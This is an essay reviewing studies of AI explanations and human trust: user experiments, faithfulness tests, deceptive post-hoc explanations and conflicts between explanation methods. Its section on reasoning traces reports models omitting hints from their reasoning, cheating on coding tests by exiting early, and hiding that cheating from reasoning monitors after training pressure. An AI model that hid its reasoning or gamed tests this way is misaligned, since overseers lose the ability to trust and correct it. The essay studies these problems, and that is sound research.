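*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that explanations had improved people's decisions mainly in studies where the system was much more accurate than the people using it. For example, in work by Lai and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help. The system alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more would have helped.

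Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Participants either decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The system got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. The comparison group saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

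The system's help made people more accurate on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words the answer was based on.

This average combines two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people accept the system's answers whether or not they were correct. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most of the system's mistakes there were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to rely on it less.

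Even if explanations don't change people's overall accuracy, they could do a lot of harm if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. When a system is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels a loss of about five points on its wrong ones.

The LSAT explanations were unlikely to help people spot mistakes. The researchers wrote an argument for every option and matched the arguments for wrong options to those for right ones in tone and length. A reader could still find a flaw in the logic, but the researchers meant the argument for a wrong answer to look as good as any other.

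### Reasoning traces and one-sided arguments

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested language models' explanations using a system that was right half the time. High-school graduates each judged whether eight answers to problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam were right, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each wrong judgment. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. A second model wrote the arguments after the first had answered.

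The first three columns below come from the experiment. The last two apply the same acceptance rates to a system that is right more often or less often than the one tested, although people might behave differently if they knew how accurate it was.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | Correct judgments if the system is right 90% of the time | Correct judgments if it is right 30% of the time |
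|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 6 | 59% | 50% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 72% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 64% | 54% |
| One-sided argument | 74% | 58% | 16 | 71% | 52% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 21 | 66% | 58% |

All four kinds of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and traces widened it as much as two-sided arguments did. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. These results do not fit well with the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided arguments helped them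 tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47%, for people who saw the answer alone, and was between 41% and 44% with every kind of explanation. These figures contradict another claim in the introduction, that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust.

The statistical tests do not support the claims, because the researchers compared each of the other groups only with the group that saw both sides, and never compared traces or one-sided arguments with the answer alone. People who saw both sides made significantly more correct judgments than people who saw only the answer (60% against 53%, p = 0.032). They were also significantly less likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). Both results come from a statistical model that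 allows for differences between participants and between problems. A simpler calculation in the same paper gives a range of −3 to 17 percentage points for the difference in correct judgments, which includes zero.

Traces may have helped a great deal or not at all. They widened the difference between right and wrong answers by about 15 points, but the standard error is about 10 points if we treat every judgment as independent.

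When judging whether an answer was right, people relied much more than they should have on whether they found its trace helpful. They called the trace helpful for 113 of the 200 answers, and accepted 87% of those answers, compared with 36% of the rest. The published percentages imply that 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44% of the others, so finding a trace helpful was only a weak sign that the answer was right.

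### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided arguments might help because readers can compare the two cases. In one example from the experiment, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer mostly listed mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying one in the solution. A reader who noticed this would have some reason to accept the answer. The argument against a wrong answer might be more specific, although the paper does not test whether people used the arguments this way.

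Arguments against an answer could also just make people doubt every answer, right or wrong. This does not seem to have happened in the experiment, because people accepted 57% of all answers whether they saw two-sided arguments or no explanation. With two-sided arguments, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues had less success with the idea. In one version of their experiment, the explanations supported both of the system's top two answers, for example by highlighting words that suggested a positive review in one colour and words that suggested a negative one in another. Accuracy did not differ significantly from that with one-sided explanations.

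They then tried giving both sides only when the system's confidence was low. In each set of 50 reviews, the system made eight mistakes, seven of which were among the 25 low-confidence answers. Participants agreed with the system less often on these answers, but overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

One possible reason is that the system was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so someone who became equally doubtful of all 25 would reject more right answers than wrong ones. A warning that a group of answers is less reliable than usual does not help people find the wrong ones within the group. To do that, they need information about the individual answers.

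### More confidence, with or without more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it explains. They gave 27 students visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing picture in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer, saw the system's answer, then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or text written by a language model. They could change their answer at each stage.

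Students were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing the system's answer, but their confidence in their own answers did not rise (it went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5). After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, even though they were no more accurate (49%).

The explanations did not help students recover from the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%, which could easily be chance. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the rise in confidence was still statistically significant.

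The same researchers found something very different with LSAT questions. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. ChatGPT-5 also wrote one set of explanations. A second set, written by experts, came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

| | Agreed when the system was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
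|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the system alone (60%). This is the clearest case so far of explanations helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Simple compliance could not have produced this result, because more compliant students would have corrected fewer of the system's mistakes.

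However, the study had only 20 students in each group and ten questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, so one is probably a copying error. The difference in overall accuracy was large and highly significant, but this is less certain for the improvement on wrong answers alone.

The researchers suggest that written explanations work better for verbal questions than for visual puzzles because readers do not have to translate words into shapes. This is only one possibility, since the two experiments also used different models and different explanations. Another is that ChatGPT-5's explanations were worse when its answers were wrong, which would have helped careful readers spot the wrong answers. The experts' arguments for wrong answers were designed to avoid that weakness.

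### The cost of checking

A person can sometimes check an answer much more easily than find it. Working out by hand whether 8,633 is prime takes a while, but if a system says it isn't prime because it equals 89 × 97, anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. An explanation like this helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, however much they trust the system.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) summarises Fok and Weld (2024) as arguing that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. It cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for a second condition, that people will verify an answer only if doing so takes little enough effort.

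The second condition can reflect a sensible use of time rather than laziness. Suppose accepting a wrong answer wastes ten minutes and the system is right 90% of the time. Accepting answers without checking then wastes an average of one minute per answer, so a reliable check is worth making if it takes less than a minute. An explanation that shortens the check from three minutes to 20 seconds makes it worthwhile. But if the system were right 99% of the time, accepting answers without checking would waste an average of only six seconds, and even the 20-second check would not be worth making. People who rely on a very accurate system will sensibly let some mistakes through unless the mistakes are serious or the checks are very quick.

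This account can explain some of the mixed results. A student can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question's wording, but someone who reads a paragraph about a visual puzzle still has to do most of the work of solving it. The first LSAT experiment shows, however, that being able to check an argument is not enough. Among people in Bansal and colleagues' study who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those who judged reviews said they used them to check the system's reasoning, compared with 2% of those who answered LSAT questions.

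The entrance-exam experiment partly tests this account, because participants said in advance whether they could solve each problem. When they thought they could solve it with more time, they judged correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone, 62% with a reasoning trace and 64% with arguments on both sides. When they said they could not solve it at all, the figures were 47%, 59% and 57%. The gains were somewhat larger when checking was more feasible, as the account predicts. They were still considerable for problems people said they could not solve, perhaps because spotting a bad step is easier than producing a good solution. The groups were too small for the detailed results to be reliable.

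People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence, as they seem to have done in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. They could then miss mistakes by the system that they would have found by reading the evidence.

### Finding the mistake in a long explanation

The layout of an explanation affects how easy it is to check. Lim and colleagues asked 50 people to look for mistakes in GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, including a plain list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers started with reasoning that led to the right answer, then added one mistake to some of it.

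| | Located the mistake | Reported a mistake when there was none | Chose it as their favourite format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan and execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people do not prefer the formats that best help them verify reasoning, but the evidence for a difference in preference is very weak. The gap between 26% and 22% is 13 people against 11. Participants were also fairly good at judging the formats. Plain steps got the most votes for making errors detectable. Smaller problems got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, and people did locate errors well with that format.

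Judging from the percentages, people found about 21 of 22 mistakes in the plain steps and 12 of 21 in the plan and execution. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The difference in false alarms is much weaker evidence, because it is probably only two people against five.

Splitting the reasoning into a plan and its execution gives readers more to compare, and a mistake that affects both parts may be harder to locate. Whatever the cause, a more organised explanation can be harder to check. The experiment still gives a favourable picture of how well people check reasoning, because the researchers told participants to look for mistakes, which someone reading a chatbot's reasoning at work may not do.

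### Deciding before seeing the answer

If people rely too much on a system because they see its answer before thinking about the question, it may help to have them think first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think for themselves. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that requiring people to commit to their own judgment before seeing the system's advice reduced overreliance, and could improve joint performance even when explanations were available.

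Deciding first also means that the explanation can't influence whether people initially agree with the system. But it takes longer and doesn't fully solve the problem. The students in the puzzle experiment answered every puzzle before they saw any advice, and explanations still raised their confidence without improving their accuracy.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, also had people decide first, and looked at what happened when they disagreed with the system. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. After each of 30 questions, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

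Trust strongly affected whether doctors relied on the system, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Doctors switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors therefore need a reason to take the system more seriously when their trust is low and less seriously when it is high.

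Srinivasan and Thomason chose which explanations to show based on how much participants trusted the system. When trust was 4 or lower, participants saw a short argument for the system's answer. This reduced their rejection of right answers by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the system was overconfident. In a separate test, participants whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23%.

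Either result alone might reflect a general shift towards accepting or rejecting answers. But Srinivasan and Thomason also added the share of wrong answers people accepted to the share of right answers they rejected. This total falls only if the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grows. It fell by 9% to 38% when people with low trust saw supporting arguments, and by 19% to 36% when people with high trust saw opposing ones. So participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least when their trust was very low or very high.

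Showing supporting arguments every time worked less well, and made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who were always shown arguments saw so many misleading ones that they stopped trusting any of them. The arguments may also have made people with moderate or high trust too willing to accept the answer. Either way, whether an explanation helps depends on how much the reader already trusts the system.

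Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. In another test, making people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the system's answer, without any explanation, also reduced overreliance. For people with low trust, a ten-second wait before the answer, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help. So the content of the supporting arguments probably mattered, although the two delays came at different points in the decision.

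The method is hard to use outside an experiment because it requires measuring how much each person trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants about their trust after every question, which would soon become tiresome at work. They also tried to infer trust from participants' behaviour, but the estimates were too inaccurate to identify moments of low and high trust.

### Explaining a system's limits in advance

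A simpler approach is to explain a system's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each rated 15 predictions by a system that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Everyone saw the same kinds of explanation with each prediction, including a heatmap and a reliability score, so the experiment cannot show whether those explanations helped.

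The groups differed only in their introduction to the system. One group saw no examples, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and various measures of the system's performance.

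They conclude that only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual predictions. The evidence for this is weak. In those trust ratings, the group that learned about the limitations differed significantly only from the group that saw no examples, and only on three of the six measures of performance. The disclosure group had also seen two examples, so the disclosure may not have caused the difference. That group also trusted the predictions more, at about 73 out of 100 compared with 67, although a warning would be expected to lower trust.

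The set of 15 predictions each person saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in the calibration of these trust ratings, compared with 3% for the introduction. Several of the study's calibration measures compared people's ratings with the system's performance on the predictions they saw, so calibration on those measures would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. Ventura and colleagues think participants noticed how good the predictions were, but the sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

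Calibration did not improve over the 15 predictions, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the patients' actual diagnoses. They could compare the heatmap only with the reliability score.

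## Whether the explanation itself can be believed

In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, people could see which patch of skin a heatmap marked, but not whether the system had really used that patch. Most people who read an explanation are in a similar position. This suggests an argument that explanations cannot create trust by themselves:

1. An explanation gives someone a reason to trust a system only if they believe that it is accurate.
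2. The explanation comes from the system, from its owner, or from a tool that analyses the system.
3. To believe that the explanation is accurate, they have to trust that source.
4. The explanation cannot justify this trust by itself, and a second explanation of why the source is reliable would raise the same problem.

If all of this is right, trust in an explanation always depends on trust in something else. This is a regress argument, because each time we say what the trust depends on, we can ask again why that should be trusted.

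The mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, but the argument here is only about good reasons for trust. An explanation can provide a good reason without being perfectly accurate. Many XAI methods approximate a complicated system with a simple one that works in a completely different way. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* compares these methods to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but can still provide genuine understanding of it. For example, a calculation that ignores air resistance predicts the fall of a hammer very well and the fall of a feather very badly. An explanation therefore needs to be accurate enough for the case at hand. Someone deciding whether to trust a system has to know in which cases the simplified explanation fails, as the calculation does for the feather, and they cannot learn this from the explanation itself.

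A very simple model can serve as its own explanation. If a bank decides on loans with a small decision tree, an applicant can read the tree and needs no tool to interpret it. But she still has to trust that the bank actually uses this tree.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that believing an explanation requires trusting its source. The main reply is that people can check some explanations for themselves. Anyone can multiply the factors of 8,633 to confirm that it is not prime, whoever supplied them. This stops the regress for explanations of this kind. But the factors confirm only the answer, which the system might have found in some other way before adding the factors. People who can check every answer also don't need to trust the system, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that those who know how to solve a problem can often check the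 answer without an explanation.

A record of past checks can support trust in answers that nobody has checked. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think explanations build trust between people in this way. We test an expert's explanations and decisions over time, sometimes with the help of other experts, and an expert who expects to keep dealing with us has an incentive to be truthful. An explanation that nobody can test no longer raises trust, and someone who explains a decision only once may have no incentive to be truthful. Both problems can arise when a bank refuses a loan.

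The regress also applies to thermometers, textbooks and human experts. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends opaque AI in science on the related ground that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in research done entirely by people. The regress therefore shows only that explanations need support from something else, such as tests or a good record, not that believing them is unreasonable. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that some need for trust would remain even if the explainer had complete knowledge, communicated perfectly and wanted the same thing as the listener. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and finds that more knowledgeable explainers may have more difficulty explaining what they know.

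### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a system for detecting pneumonia has learned to recognise one hospital's stamp, because that hospital sends it many more pneumonia cases than the others do. A heatmap that marks the stamp would be faithful, but many doctors would think it was a mistake. If researchers asked doctors to compare it with a heatmap that marks the cloudy part of the lung, the doctors might well give the second a higher rating, because it is plausible, even though it is unfaithful.

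Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes. If covering the stamp changes the diagnosis and covering the cloudy area does not, the heatmap that highlights the stamp is the faithful one. A doctor who sees only the heatmap cannot run this test.

Some early work on XAI claimed that explanations help produce trust if they are faithful. LIME, one of the first popular explanation tools, makes many slightly altered versions of a case, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. In the 2016 paper that introduced it, quoted by Visser and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that explaining predictions helps to get people to trust machine learning "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible". Duenser and Douglas, however, found that the papers they reviewed rarely discussed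 whether the explanations were accurate or reliable.

### The bouncer problem

A bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour will not admit it. He might tell a customer that the problem is her white shoes. She can confirm that her shoes are white and that he has refused to let her in, so his explanation fits everything she knows.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that an online service can always deceive a user in this way. They divide the information about each user into legitimate features and forbidden ones, such as age or sex, and consider a service that makes yes-or-no decisions. The service proceeds in three steps:

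1. It makes its real decision with a model that uses forbidden features.
2. It builds a second model that uses only legitimate features and makes the same decision about this user.
3. It gives the user an accurate explanation of the second model.

A suitable second model always exists because it has to match only one decision, and half of all possible models that use only legitimate features match it. The service can build a different one for each user, so every explanation is consistent with the decision it accompanies.

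The lies can still conflict with one another. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, a bouncer turns away a 62-year-old and blames his disguise, but lets in a 49-year-old wearing the same disguise. They call this an incoherent pair, meaning two people who have the same legitimate features but get different decisions. One such pair proves that the service uses a forbidden feature, and any service that does so must have at least one such pair. But an auditor who has found no pair cannot be certain that none exists without testing every possible combination of features.

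To see how hard these pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks to judge credit risk from a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. They replaced customers' forbidden features with those of other customers and counted how often the decision changed. If a share p of these replacements produces an incoherent pair, an auditor who tests n pairs at random will miss them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many pairs the auditor must test to have a 99% or 99.9% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair.

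| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for a 99% chance | Pairs for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper gives the figures in the last column but mislabels them as 99% confidence figures, and it swaps the figures for age and employment. The correct figures for 99% confidence are about a third lower.

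Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that the deception is hard to detect in practice. That is true for a rejected applicant, who has only one case. A regulator could easily submit 2,000 applications automatically, unless the service limited the number of queries. The service could also recognise the artificial applications and treat them fairly. An audit that finds nothing rules out only discrimination that is at least about as common as the auditor assumed. If a forbidden feature changed one decision in 100,000, 2,000 tests would almost certainly miss it.

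Some discrimination produces no incoherent pairs. Suppose a bank refuses people from certain postcodes, and postcode closely tracks ethnicity. If postcode counts as a legitimate feature, changing an applicant's ethnicity and nothing else will never change the decision. To detect the discrimination, an auditor would have to compare how often the bank accepts people from different ethnic groups.

Neither of these audits uses the service's explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that an examiner must be able to query the system even to check that an explanation has anything to do with a decision, and that she could then test the decisions directly. They conclude that she should ignore the explanations. This is good advice when the company has something to hide, since it will not choose explanations that suggest where to look. The advice is less convincing when both sides want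 to find faults, as when a company debugs its own model, because an explanation that highlights the hospital's stamp can then suggest a test that nobody had thought of.

### When explanation methods disagree

Honest explanations can also conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used tools such as LIME. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely and another that it had made refusal less likely.

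Krishna and colleagues propose six measures of disagreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the features that are also in the same position. If one method ranks the top three features as income, missed payments and age, and another ranks them as missed payments, income and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

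These conflicts do not always mean that one method is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses people only if they have both a low income and a missed payment, and Mr Smith has both. He would have got the loan with either a higher income or a clean payment record. Both counterfactuals are faithful, and nothing in the model makes either one the real reason. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person when they used a typical opaque model on the German credit data. A bank could truthfully give whichever one was hardest to challenge.

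In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose testing an explanation by checking whether different methods agree on it. If several methods with the same purpose but different weaknesses give the same explanation, it is less likely to be caused by one method's flaws.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they are independent, including in the mistakes they make. Suppose one of ten features is the most influential, and two methods each identify it 60% of the time, independently of each other. Both will be right 36% of the time. If each picks one of the other nine at random when it is wrong, they will agree on a wrong feature only about 2% of the time, so a feature they agree on has about a 95% chance of being correct. But if both pick the same eye-catching feature whenever they are wrong, they will agree on it 16% of the time, and the chance that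 a feature they agree on is correct falls to about 69%.

Schuster and Boge cite a study in which several kinds of saliency map looked strikingly similar whether the network had been trained or was still in its random initial state. Agreement between such maps may therefore depend more on the image than on the network. Bordt and colleagues found something similar with SHAP, a popular tool that divides responsibility for an output among the input features. Its explanations of a 96% accurate breast-cancer classifier were hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels.

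Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to pass a test before anyone compares it with others. It must give similar explanations of similar cases and models, and different explanations of different ones. This would exclude the saliency maps that could not be used to tell a trained network from an untrained one. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the remaining methods could still be wrong. They leave it to future experiments, on models for which the correct explanation is known, to measure how often explanations that pass both the test and the comparison are correct.

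Developers can also train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents one way to do this. If the training makes the model simpler, the agreement may be genuine. But it could also make the methods agree without making them more faithful, so agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the developer has trained for it.

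### What reasoning traces leave out

When a language model describes its own reasoning, the description is another output of the same model. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls such descriptions "exoplanations" because they do not accurately explain the model's behaviour, and considers it deceptive design to present them as explanations. It warns that they can give people false confidence at first and damage even deserved trust once people learn they are inaccurate.

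In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other justifications and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length before they answer. The researchers added hints about the answer to the questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. On average, the trace did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

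Claude's traces that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long, on average, as those that mentioned it, and often seemed to work through the options one by one. A long, careful-looking trace is therefore not a sign of a faithful one, although long explanations tend to make people more confident in an answer. The experiment does not show that the rest of each trace was false, because it tested for only one influence, which the researchers could identify because they had put it there.

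Traces can still be useful evidence of misbehaviour. *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), an article on the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞, summarises a 2025 OpenAI study of models that cheated on programming tasks, for example by exiting a test early so that it seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. A trace that describes cheating is good evidence that the model cheated, but the absence of such a description is weaker evidence that the model was honest, and how much weaker depends on how the developer trained it.

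Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of cheating, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

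Even if developers avoid penalising a model's reasoning, the model may be able to control what it writes there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the test for it did not exist yet. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

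### Whether experts fare better

Unlike ordinary users, experts can retrain a model, cover part of an image or plant a hint, but they may still not know which explanation to believe. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and why. In 86% of their responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Krishna and colleagues also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists did not understand popular interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models.

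Bordt and colleagues consider an examiner with full access to the source code and training data. She can establish that the company's explanation tool works properly and that nobody has tampered with it. But if two sound tools give conflicting explanations, she generally cannot show that either is correct.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts inside a model do, so that they don't have to rely on the model's own account. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that such research would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less hopeful in *Interpretability Will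 Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that these tools still leave too much of a model unexplained to rule out deception, and that developers should use them as one safeguard among several.

These positions are closer than they sound. The exercise shows that experts can find a fault when they know there is one. A developer who wants to release a model needs to know whether it has any serious faults, and a search that finds none is reassuring only if it would probably have found any that existed. Repeating the exercise with many different planted faults would show how often the tools miss the kinds of faults that people know how to plant.

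Schuster and Boge cite the argument that experts have less need to understand a system's inner workings if they test it extensively. They reply that it is unclear how much testing is enough, since systems can fail when someone changes an input imperceptibly, or succeed by using irrelevant clues. The pneumonia system that recognises a stamp would do well on every test that used X-rays from the same hospitals. Its developers would discover the problem if they tested it on X-rays from other hospitals, or if a heatmap led them to cover the stamp.

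## Trust that does not come from explanations

If the pneumonia system did well on X-rays from a dozen other hospitals, its developers would have good reason to trust it, even if they never learned how it worked. People can also trust an AI system for many other reasons, such as seeing good results, hearing a colleague recommend it, or getting used to it. So people do sometimes trust a system without an explanation. The claim that trust requires explanations is more defensible if it means that people shouldn't trust a system without one.

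### Records and reputations

The most obvious alternative to explaining a system is to tell people how often it is right. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which laypeople did a series of tasks with a model's help. Those told the model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Halfway through, participants learned how often the model had actually been right, which affected how often they agreed with it afterwards.

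| Accuracy that participants observed | Later agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 75% |
| 80% | 80–85% |
| 100% | 85–90% |

Stated and observed accuracy both changed behaviour in the right direction, but not by much. A difference of 35 percentage points in stated accuracy changed agreement by six points, and a difference of 45 points in observed accuracy changed it by 10 to 15. Agreement includes cases where participants would have given the same answer anyway, which partly explains why all the agreement figures are so high.

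Sometimes people make poor use of an accurate system. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), which Buijsman also describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could change their answers after seeing those of a system that was 86% accurate. They were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their own answer in 72% of disagreements. That can't fully explain the result, because if they had switched in the other 28% regardless of whether the system was right, their accuracy would have risen to about 64%. Either they switched more readily when the system was wrong, or it did much worse than 86% on the reviews they saw.

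People can also rely on a system just because it is AI. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people in a game with financial risks followed advice because an AI had generated it, even when it contradicted the available information and their own judgment. This reliance doesn't depend on how good the particular system is, so any trust behind it is unwarranted.

People in an organisation can base their trust in an AI system on more than explanations. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, argue that research on trustworthy AI usually considers one user and one system, and overlooks how much organisational accountability affects people's trust. They draw on ethnographic studies (long observation of people at work) of breast cancer screening and cancer treatment planning. For example, a radiologist who reads mammograms with an AI system might want to know who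 approved it, who checks its results, and who has to answer for a missed cancer, none of which would tell her how the system reaches its outputs.

Trust in a system can be warranted even when it rests on the organisation behind the system. If a hospital withdraws systems that perform badly, a system's continued use is evidence that it works. But if the hospital never withdraws any, continued use isn't evidence of quality, and radiologists who rely on it would go on trusting a system that got worse. Similarly, certificates are informative only if bad systems fail to get them.

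### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend trust in opaque medical systems with a view called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the general view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can therefore be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right because a reliable system recommended it, even if nobody can say why the system chose that dose. They acknowledge that their view does not make the system less opaque and "makes no attempts to solve" that problem.

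Reliability here means more than a good score on a test. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, list three kinds of evidence for it: the system's technical robustness, its fit with established scientific uses of computers, and the social process by which scientists accept results. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that face shape does not indicate criminality.

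The example is convincing, but it also shows how hard it is to do without explanations altogether. Experts can reject the face system because they know that faces are all it has to go on. An X-ray, however, is exactly what the pneumonia system should be looking at, so experts could not reject that system until they found out it was using the stamp.

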